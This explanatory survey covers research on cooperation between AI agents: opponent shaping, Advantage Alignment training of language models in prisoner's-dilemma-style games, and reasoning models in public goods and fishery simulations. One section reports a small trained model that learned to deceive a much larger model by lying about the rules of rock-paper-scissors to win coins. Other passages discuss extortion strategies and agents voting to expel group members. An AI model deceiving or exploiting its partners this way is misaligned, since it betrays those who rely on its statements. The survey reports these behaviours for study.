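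Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping. Each agent's policy in their prisoner's dilemma consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. An ordinary learner adjusts its probabilities to raise its own expected return, V¹, and takes its partner's policy as given. A shaping agent tries to raise

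V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

where θ¹ and θ² are the two policies and Δθ² is the step that the partner is about to learn. That step depends on how the agent itself plays, so the agent can play in a way that teaches its partner to cooperate.

Mutual cooperation gave each player −1 per round in this game, and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of shapers −1.06. The shapers' play matched tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the ordinary learners. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner in a separate test. The table gives the agent's own average return:

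| | Partner learns ordinarily | Partner shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent learns ordinarily | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| Agent shapes | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent does better by shaping, whether its partner is a shaper or an ordinary learner. In a mixed pair the shaper scores higher, but the ordinary learner still does better than it would with another ordinary learner. Adding a further level of foresight, in which the agent assumes its partner is also a shaper, didn't help. Such an agent scored −1.17 against a shaper, compared with −1.04 for an ordinary shaper.

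The basic shaper assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two shapers meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. In a grid-world game where an agent loses 2 points if its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour, shapers that could read their partner's exact policy took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the policy from the partner's moves. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately. Better prediction of the partner therefore went with more cooperation, at least among agents that used the prediction to shape.

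### Three dilemmas for language models

Piche and colleagues had language models play three games, each lasting ten rounds. The first was the prisoner's dilemma. The instructions labeled the two moves A and B and never named the game, because it had probably appeared in the models' training data.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth either 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents know all the values. At least one kind of item is worth more to one agent than to the other. The agents simultaneously propose how many of each to keep. If their proposals for hats add up to no more than the number of hats, each agent gets what it proposed. Otherwise the game divides the hats in proportion to the two proposals.

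In the third game, Trust-and-Split, the agents have only ten coins to divide, but each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents each send one message before they make their proposals. At the end of the round both see the hands and the proposals, so an agent can find out whether its partner lied.

Cooperating in the two splitting games means leaving items to whoever values them more, and defecting means claiming everything. In Trust-and-Split, for example, two cooperators give all ten coins to the agent with the winning hand, who gets 100 while the other gets nothing. Each wins half the time, so both average 50 per round. Two defectors each end up with five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, so both average 27.5.

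| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 141.7 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 25 | 52.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

All three games are prisoner's dilemmas, but the temptation to defect is stronger in some than in others. In the first, exploiting a cooperator gains 2 points, as much as mutual cooperation gains over mutual defection. In Trust-and-Split, exploiting a cooperator gains 2.5 points, a ninth of the 22.5 that mutual cooperation gains over mutual defection. If the strength of the temptation decided the outcome, cooperation should have been easiest to maintain in Trust-and-Split.

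### Training for own reward

The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each played against a copy of itself and learned by a method called GRPO, which compares several games that start from the same random conditions and makes a model's choices more likely if they led to more reward than the model got in the other games. Piche and colleagues adjusted only a small set of parameters added to each model.

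In all three games, the models' average rewards ended at the level of mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above that level and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly rose above it before falling back. The Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to claiming everything, which was probably an improvement on how they had played before.

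The trained agents in Split No-Comm asked for as much as possible of every item, even those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands to each other truthfully and then both claimed all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because a partner that always claims everything ignores the message.

An agent can't learn to avoid retaliation until its partner retaliates, and this is a likelier reason for the defection than the known end of the game. As long as the partner's next move doesn't depend on what the agent does now, defecting raises the agent's reward in every round, and the learning rule reinforces it. The partner learns to defect at the same time and for the same reason. Piche and colleagues report no difference when the number of rounds was random, so the models probably weren't reasoning backwards from round ten.

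A lack of capacity doesn't explain the result in the prisoner's dilemma either. An untrained Qwen model played tit-for-tat fairly well when the researchers instructed it to, so it could already carry out a strategy that sustains cooperation. Training it for its own reward led it to a different strategy. Similar instructions did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games, where an agent has to judge from the values and proposals whether its partner has just cooperated. Reciprocity seems to be harder there, much as joint hunting was harder than hunting alone in Wolfpack.

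### The Advantage Alignment update

Foerster and colleagues' method is impractical for language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, as Piche and colleagues note. They instead used a form of opponent shaping that needs less computation, from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024).

The method works with advantages. An agent's advantage in round t is how much better it can expect to do after the moves just made than it expected beforehand. Ordinary learning makes an action more likely if the agent's advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage with

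A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + γ³A¹ₜ₋₃ + …)

- A¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage in the current round, which is all that ordinary learning uses.
- A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round. It is positive if the round went better than expected for the partner.
- The bracket adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent ones counting for more. It is positive if the game has recently gone well for the agent.
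- β (beta) sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor. With β at zero, only ordinary learning remains.

Duque and colleagues derive the product of the partner's advantage and the agent's past from a model in which the partner tries to maximise its own return and chooses actions with higher Q-values more often. If the partner's earlier moves were good for the agent, the agent gains by treating the partner well afterwards, because this makes those moves more valuable to the partner. If the moves were bad for the agent, it gains by treating the partner badly, which makes them less valuable.

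Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma. With these values, suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.8 for the agent and +2 for its partner, and defecting has the same advantages with opposite signs. If the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the three previous rounds, the bracket is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 2.44, and multiplying it by βγ gives about 1.1. Cooperating then scores −0.8 + 1.1 × 2 = +1.4.

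| | Ordinary learning | After three good rounds | After three bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.8 | +1.4 | −3.0 |
| Defect | +0.8 | −1.4 | +3.0 |

Ordinary learning favours defection whatever happened in earlier rounds. With the added term, learning favours cooperation when earlier rounds went well and defection when they went badly, which is roughly tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues' small networks learned a policy close to this in games of 16 rounds. For more than two agents, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds one such term for each other agent.

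Training with this method requires each partner's advantages, and therefore its rewards. This is a practical drawback because two companies that trained their agents separately would not normally share that information. After training, the agent uses only the information available to any player.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero when the two policies already form a Nash equilibrium. Constant defection by both players is such an equilibrium, so the term can steer learners away from it before they reach it but can't move a pair that already always defects. Piche and colleagues found that when the term was very strong, agents could increase it by doing badly themselves, because their own poor past results and a bad result for the partner both count as negative, which makes their product positive.

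### Results with and without the term

Piche and colleagues made one other change when they trained Qwen 2.5, the 7-billion-parameter model, with Advantage Alignment. In half the games the agent played against an earlier version of itself. They kept GRPO's comparison between games with the same random starting conditions, which reduces the noise in the advantages. They then removed each component in turn, with three training runs per variant:

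| Average reward per round | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the same-start comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

Without the alignment term, rewards were at or close to the level of mutual defection in every game. But the term isn't always enough. Agents in Split No-Comm also needed earlier versions of themselves as partners, and those in Trust-and-Split needed the less noisy comparison. Both additions make it easier to learn a policy that the objective already favours, without changing the objective, so implementation difficulty still matters once the objective is right.

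The main experiment had eight runs per game. Two runs in each splitting game still ended in greedy play, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. Piche and colleagues attribute the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used when it generated text and those used in training. The model's language then deteriorated, and it often failed to follow the required format. These failures lower the averages. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split averaged 27.5, the six successful ones must have averaged about 46 out of a possible 50.

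If each run had a one-in-four chance of failing, all three would fail less than 2 per cent of the time. The collapse without the alignment term is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. Whether the method works for other models is much less certain. Piche and colleagues also trained Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, in Trust-and-Split, using the same settings without tuning them for that model. All three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

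### Greedy, generous and reciprocal agents

A simpler way to make agents cooperate is to reward each one for the sum of both agents' rewards. Piche and colleagues trained agents this way for Trust-and-Split and then paired the three kinds of trained agent. Each cell gives the average reward of the agent named in the row:

| | Greedy partner | Summed-reward partner | Advantage Alignment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
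| Trained for own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Trained for summed reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Agents trained for the summed reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents exploited them. With a summed-reward partner, a greedy agent earned less than 1 point more than another summed-reward agent would have, while the partner earned 32 points less. A cooperator that always claimed the coins when it held the winning hand would have averaged 25 points against a greedy agent. The summed-reward agents averaged only 17.5, so they probably gave coins away even in some rounds when they held the winning hand.

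The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners, but they took somewhat more than their share from the summed-reward agents. In Split No-Comm, they also took more than their share from a program that always cooperated, earning 134 to its 102.7.

Suppose two owners each have to choose one of these agents. If the other owner's agent is greedy, a greedy agent earns 27.5 and one trained with Advantage Alignment earns 26.2. If the other owner's agent uses Advantage Alignment, a greedy agent earns 30.0 and an Advantage Alignment agent earns 41.6. The choice between these two has the payoffs of a stag hunt, with no greed and a small amount of fear (1.3 points). The summed-reward agent is never the best choice for its owner, although a pair of them earns the most. The fear is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is unclear how much an owner would risk by choosing Advantage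 Alignment first.

### A small model that exploits a large one

Piche and colleagues also trained the Qwen model for its own reward in Trust-and-Split against a fixed opponent about seventeen times its size. The opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with roughly 120 billion parameters, on a setting that limits how much it reasons before answering. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the large one, and the gap between their rewards kept growing.

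One of the small model's methods was to lie about the rules of rock, paper, scissors. When it held scissors and the large model held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and the large model should ask for fewer. The large model accepted this. In the printed example, the large model reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether its partner might be deceiving it. In a single run, the small model learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, in the same way after about 150 steps.

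The researchers then trained new agents to maximize their own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. Over eight runs, the new agents couldn't exploit it and learned to cooperate. Sandholm and Crites's learners had also found the best reply to a fixed tit-for-tat player. So naive learners, which end up defecting against each other, can learn to cooperate with a partner that already retaliates.

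A 7-billion-parameter agent thus resisted a kind of opponent that exploited a model many times larger. This doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because the large model had no training in the game, reasoned little, and could not learn from game to game, while its opponent practised against it. Deng and colleagues' table-based seller was similarly exploited when it had stopped learning and kept its price high against a deep learner that was still adapting.

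The effect of the training objective is clearer. Piche and colleagues made the same model greedy, generous or reciprocal by changing how they trained it. Models from three families all became greedy when trained for their own reward. But those models differed in size by only a factor of two, so the experiments provide little evidence about how size affects behavior under a given objective. To find out, researchers would have to train models of, say, 7 and 120 billion parameters with each objective and pair them in every combination. They would also have to vary how much the large model reasons, since more reasoning might help it detect a lie about scissors.

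### Rewarding social skill

The reward also affects whether reinforcement learning improves a model's social skills at all. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models of similar size on games such as Avalon and Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to identify or mislead one another. Training that rewarded only winning was unreliable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but fell to about 0.38 by the end.

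When the researchers instead rewarded correct guesses about who belonged to which team, Qwen 2.5's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. Models also learned to sway other players' votes when the researchers rewarded that effect directly. These are contests between teams, so the results don't show whether the models became more cooperative. Reading others well could help an agent recognise a trustworthy partner or choose someone to exploit.

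### Working out who the partner is

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced cooperation without adding a term like that of Advantage Alignment. They used small networks that take the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma as input and can adjust their play to it during the game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed partner whose probabilities of cooperating, given the previous round, were random. The agent received no label showing which kind of partner it had.

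Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other under two learning methods, one of them ordinary independent learning. When Weis and colleagues trained agents only against another learner, the agents ended up defecting. Agents also defected when they trained on the mixture but received information about the partner's identity at the start of each game.

The researchers explain this in three steps, which they tested one at a time:

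1. Varied partners force an agent to work out during the game whom it is facing and to adapt its play.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion, in which its partner plays so that cooperating is the best reply but keeps the larger share of the reward. A new agent trained against a fixed copy of the adaptive one learned to do exactly this.
3. When two extorting agents train against each other, each pushes the other towards more cooperation, and both end up cooperating.

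An agent that already knows it faces another learner has no need to adapt during the game, so its partner has no adaptation to shape. Being able to infer a partner's behaviour makes an agent easier to exploit at first. Cooperation appears only when both agents have this ability and try to use it against each other.

This may also help explain the greedy language models. They can adapt to a partner during a conversation, but Piche and colleagues trained them against copies of themselves, much like the agents that defected when Weis and colleagues removed the varied partners. Adding earlier versions of the model without the alignment term didn't help, perhaps because those versions played too much alike. Weis and colleagues expect varied partners to work for language models too, but they tested only small networks. A direct test would train Piche and colleagues' models for their own reward,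 with β at zero, against a wide range of fixed strategies as well as each other.

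## Reasoning models in public goods games

Piche and colleagues' language models learned to play greedily by practising the games. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, may make the same choice without practice by working out the payoffs. In two sets of experiments from 2025, reasoning models mostly contributed less to a common fund than other models. But in a game about a shared fish stock, models that were better at the arithmetic kept the stock alive for longer.

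### Why contributing nothing pays

In a public goods game, each player receives some points and decides how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund and splits it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. If each of N players starts with e points and one of them contributes c, that player ends with

(e − c) + α × (sum of all contributions) ÷ N

where α (alpha) is the multiplier. A contributed point is worth α to the group but only α/N to the player who gave it. The game is a dilemma when α is above 1 and below N, because a contribution then benefits the group and costs the contributor.

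In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used groups of four with a multiplier of 2. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them.

| Other players who contribute | Points for contributing | Points for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points earns 50 more in every row, so greed and fear both equal 50. Yet each player ends with 200 points if all four contribute, compared with 100 if all four keep their points.

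Neither option takes skill to carry out, so difficulty of execution, which may explain the results in Gathering and Wolfpack, is not a factor here. Comparing the payoffs is harder, and a player that does so correctly and cares only about its own points will find that defecting is better in a single round.

### More reasoning steps, fewer contributions

Li and Shirado started with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length unless asked to. It contributed in 96 of 100 single-round games. They then made it write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing, a technique called chain of thought. With five or six steps its cooperation rate was about 60 per cent lower, and it did not recover with more steps, standing at 0.33 with 15. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by a similar amount, 57.7 per cent.

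These additions may have done more than give the model time to think. The request to reconsider included the instruction to "consider the outcomes", which directs attention to the points. In one five-step example, the model's last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the instructions had given it no goal. Given that goal, keeping the points follows directly from the arithmetic.

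Li and Shirado also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies, with 100 trials per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives double. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of 100 points to give away.

| Models (without → with reasoning) | Public goods: contributed | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Dictator game: average share given |
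|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 49.6% → 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47.3% → 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 48.8% → 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41.0% → 32.1% |

Cooperation rates fall with reasoning in every comparison, but the size of the drop varies widely. Between the two Gemini models, cooperation fell from almost constant to almost absent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed in the first two games. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it uses one model with its reasoning mode off and on. The other rows compare two separately released models, which may differ in more than reasoning.

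DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without a reasoning mode, so its reasoning counterpart could hardly cooperate less. V3 may have written out an analysis anyway, since the models could answer in free text. But V3 also gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game, where giving brings no return. Because a model can be generous in one game and defect in another, it is hard to call any of these models selfish or cooperative in general.

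Reasoning did not consistently make models less willing to punish others. In 100 trials each, o1 paid 59 times to punish a player who had taken points from someone else, and GPT-4o paid 98 times. In the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, reasoning lowered punishment in one game and raised it in two others.

### Fast and slow decisions in people

The title of Li and Shirado's paper refers to a 2012 experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more often than people who took longer. Rand and colleagues concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and decide against it when they reflect.

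Li and Shirado note that researchers still debate this interpretation, and one paper they cite reports that extreme time pressure favours selfish choices. Decision times alone can't settle the debate, because people who are already sure of contributing have less to think about. Their speed could result from their attitude rather than cause their choice.

The comparison with intuition is even weaker for language models. The o1 model took about 26 seconds to answer and GPT-4o about 2, but these are different models, so the gap is little evidence of what a given model would do with more time. Li and Shirado suggest that GPT-4o's quick generosity comes from training with human feedback, which rewards helpful and considerate answers. If so, a short answer may reflect how the company wanted the model to sound, and longer reasoning may give the model more chance to act on the payoffs instead.

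### Ten rounds with the same group

In a single round, an o1 model maximizes its own score by keeping its points. The best choice is harder to determine in repeated play, because contributing may persuade others to contribute later. A player loses 50 points by contributing and gains 50 each time another player contributes. A selfish player therefore breaks even if its contribution leads to one extra contribution by another player, and gains if it leads to more.

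Li and Shirado tested GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in every possible mix, for ten rounds. After each round, they told the models how many others had contributed and gave each model another 100 points. They did not tell the models how many rounds there would be. Over 100 runs, groups of four GPT-4o models averaged 3,932 points and groups of four o1 models averaged 740.

These figures appear to be the group's gain compared with everyone keeping all their points. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, and four players can make 40 contributions in ten rounds, so a group can gain at most 4,000. On this reading, GPT-4o contributed about 98 per cent of the time and o1 about 18.5 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that Li and Shirado report. Over the whole game, an o1 model in an all-o1 group gained about 185 points, while a GPT-4o model in an all-GPT-4o group gained about 983.

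In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by benefiting from their contributions. As the game went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more, so the two became more alike. In groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50, so o1 lowered GPT-4o's contributions more than GPT-4o raised o1's.

The o1 models therefore did badly even by a selfish standard, but none of them could have fixed this alone. A lone contributor loses 50 points a round if the other three players never respond to its contributions. Independent learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma often end up in the same position.

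### Groups that can punish and reward

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models penalize free-riding. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's fund, which the game multiplied by 1.6.

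Agents in the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three. Agents could see what others had contributed, but their labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation or retaliate against the same agent over several rounds.

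If all seven agents joined the same group, each contributed token returned only 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 tokens to its contributor. If nobody used sanctions, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
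| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 46.83 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 36.95 | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.47 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.71 | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 | 69.3% | 0.60 |

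The first four models, which don't have built-in reasoning, all contributed more than any reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3, which almost always defected in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, contributed over 14 tokens here and never free-rode.

The three o3-mini rows complicate the conclusion that reasoning reduces cooperation. They come from one OpenAI model at three settings for how much it reasons. As the setting increased, the average contribution rose from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57, while the payoff fell from 43.71 to 41.47 to 36.95. At the highest setting, the agents earned less than they would have if everyone had kept their tokens.

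Punishment accounts for the gap. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total. A reward adds nothing, because one agent pays what another receives, but a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the agent that pays for it and three from its target. The average payoff should therefore be

40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (punishment tokens spent per agent)

For GPT-4o, which hardly punished, the first two terms give 48.2, close to its actual payoff of 48.07. For o3-mini, they give 45.6, 46.6 and 47.5 at the three settings. Its actual payoffs were about 2, 5 and 11 tokens lower, which implies that each agent spent roughly 0.5, 1.3 and 2.6 tokens per round on punishment.

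A punishment pays for itself only if it leads to at least 6.7 tokens of extra contributions, since each extra token is worth 0.6 to the group. At high effort, punishments evidently didn't lead to that much. Costly punishment isn't limited to reasoning models, since GPT-4o-mini, which has no built-in reasoning, contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less per round.

Punishment can work much better than this. In the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, people punished more often than they rewarded, and contributions averaged 18.3 tokens. When the threat of punishment is effective, players spend little on it because they seldom have to carry it out, just as two tit-for-tat players never use their punishing state.

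The rise in contributions with effort is less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers could afford only one run at high effort, compared with five each at low and medium effort. In the high-effort run, about two-thirds of the contributions were 15 tokens or more and almost a third were 5 or fewer, so the average hides a split between generous and selfish play. At low and medium effort, the agents mostly contributed around 10 tokens whatever happened.

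Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked their results by varying the setup for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with a single run for each change. Llama contributed at least 85 per cent of its tokens every time. o1-mini always cooperated less than Llama, but its behaviour varied considerably. When the prompt described the same game as a community project, its share of free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent. When the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, which reduced the net loss from contributing, its average contribution fell from 5.39 tokens to 1.43. That is odd for a model that is supposed to be calculating its payoffs, though one run is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

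### When cooperation requires calculation

In the public goods games, an agent can work out the advantage of defecting with a few lines of arithmetic, but in the simulation GovSim, agents need arithmetic to cooperate. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

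Together, the agents can catch 50 tons a month without shrinking the stock. Each ends with 120 tons if they all catch 10 tons a month for 12 months, but with only 20 tons if they empty the lake in the first month.

An agent can still gain by overfishing, depending on how the others respond. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons in the first month while the rest catch 10. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. If everyone then catches 8 tons a month, the stock stays at 80, and the greedy agent loses 22 tons over the remaining 11 months, more than the 10 it gained. If everyone instead cuts back to 6 tons for one month, the lake recovers fully, and the greedy agent loses only 4 tons and comes out 6 ahead. To judge whether overfishing is worthwhile, an agent has to understand how the stock grows and predict how the others will react.

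For each model, Piatti and colleagues ran this game and two equivalent ones, about a pasture and a polluted river, five times each. None of the models selected below was a reasoning model.

| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
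| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Qwen-72B | 0% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 |

Smaller models exhausted the resource more often, but size alone doesn't explain whether the resource lasted. Llama-3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B, yet both emptied the resource in the first month.

The researchers also tested each model on questions about the game. How accurately a model chose a sustainable catch on its own accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models, and how accurately it worked out the sustainable limit from a belief about what others would do accounted for 82 per cent. These are correlations among a small number of models, and a generally stronger model would probably do better at both the questions and the game. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch on their own at most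 30 per cent of the time. Conversation made up for some of this, as agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 per cent more than those that could.

A second experiment is better evidence that the models lacked understanding more than goodwill. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a specified amount. Average survival time rose by four months. The sentence gave the agents a limit they would otherwise have had to calculate, but it may also have hinted at what they ought to do and given them a number to agree on.

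GovSim thus resembles Wolfpack, where cooperation was the harder option and more capacity led to more of it. In a one-round public goods game, by contrast, extra calculation reveals a reason to defect. The comparison with Wolfpack applies only to what a model has to work out, since fishing less takes no more skill than fishing more.

A recent variant allows a more direct test of reasoning. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can sustain a catch of only 28 units a round, but the five agents need 35 to avoid starving. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with extended reasoning off and on.

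With reasoning on, the rate of overfishing fell from 57.7 to 35.0 per cent, and the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5 per cent (1 of 40) to 27.5 per cent (11 of 40). But all 11 of those groups survived by passing laws that removed members. Four agents could live on 28 units, so removing members made arithmetical sense, and the agents that reasoned were more likely to propose it and to vote for it. They took better care of the lake, but whether expelling a member counts as cooperation depends on whether that member's interests are included in the group's.

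### Does reasoning cause defection?

Most of the large differences in the 2025 experiments are between models that also differ in training. Li and Shirado assume that GPT-4o and o1 share their foundations because OpenAI released them in the same year, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough to confirm this. The evidence is stronger where researchers changed the amount of reasoning in a single model. The Gemini 2.5 Flash figures below come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

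| Model and game | Measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one-round public goods | Cooperation | 96% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one-round public goods | Cooperation | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| o3-mini (low and medium effort), 15-round public goods | Contribution | 9.28 | 11.07 |
| Eight models, shrinking fishery | Overfishing | 57.7% | 35.0% |

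Reasoning greatly reduced cooperation in only one of these five cases, where the researchers imposed the reasoning steps through the prompt. The change was small in both repeated dilemmas, and contributions rose in one of them. In the fishery, reasoning reduced overfishing. Reasoning therefore makes some models defect in single rounds, where defecting is the best choice for a selfish player, but this is not a general rule.

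Goals also affect cooperation, as they did in Piche and colleagues' training experiments. Neither public goods experiment gave the models a goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left it out on purpose, but their prompts showed the agent its own cumulative payoff, and the sample history included its rank. The researchers also told agents to "reason deeply about the best strategy". A model could easily conclude that it should earn as much as possible. If it does, reasoning helps it pursue a goal it guessed, and the defection comes at least partly from that guess.

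The wording of the instructions can affect cooperation even more than the choice of model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 one-round prisoner's dilemmas run by Li and Shirado, but only 8.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's repeated version. Its rate there was no more than 18.5 per cent in any round, including the first, when its partners had not yet done anything it could react to. The instructions are therefore a more likely cause than its partners' behaviour. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner, while Affonso labelled the two options with arbitrary letters.

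The size of the payoffs can affect how much a model cooperates, even though multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves a game unchanged in theory. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that rescaling the payoffs changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. Li and Shirado had seen something similar in o1, which cooperated somewhat more when players started with more points. A difference in cooperation between two models may therefore shrink or reverse when the payoffs change.

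### Models of 2026

GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini are now old models, and nobody seems to have rerun either public goods experiment on their successors. The closest evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Growing capability alone can't explain why Google's models became more cooperative over successive generations while OpenAI's smaller ones became less cooperative.

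De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had reasoning models play 20 rounds against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 17.7 per cent with one that exploited them. Older models without reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated with the generous partner about 74 per cent of the time. The newer models adjusted their cooperation to their partner's behaviour rather than simply defecting more.

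The researchers also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player as well as for the group. The newer models cooperated every time, while the older ones cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of the older models' choices evidently had little to do with the payoffs, and these models may have cooperated or defected without understanding the game. The cooperation that Li and Shirado measured in the same generation may therefore not have been generosity.

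De Melo and colleagues caution that the two groups of models differ in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones, in the main runs, did not. Even with their reasoning reduced, the newer models did better than the older group at the harmony game, so at least part of the improvement came from something other than extra reasoning at the time of the decision.

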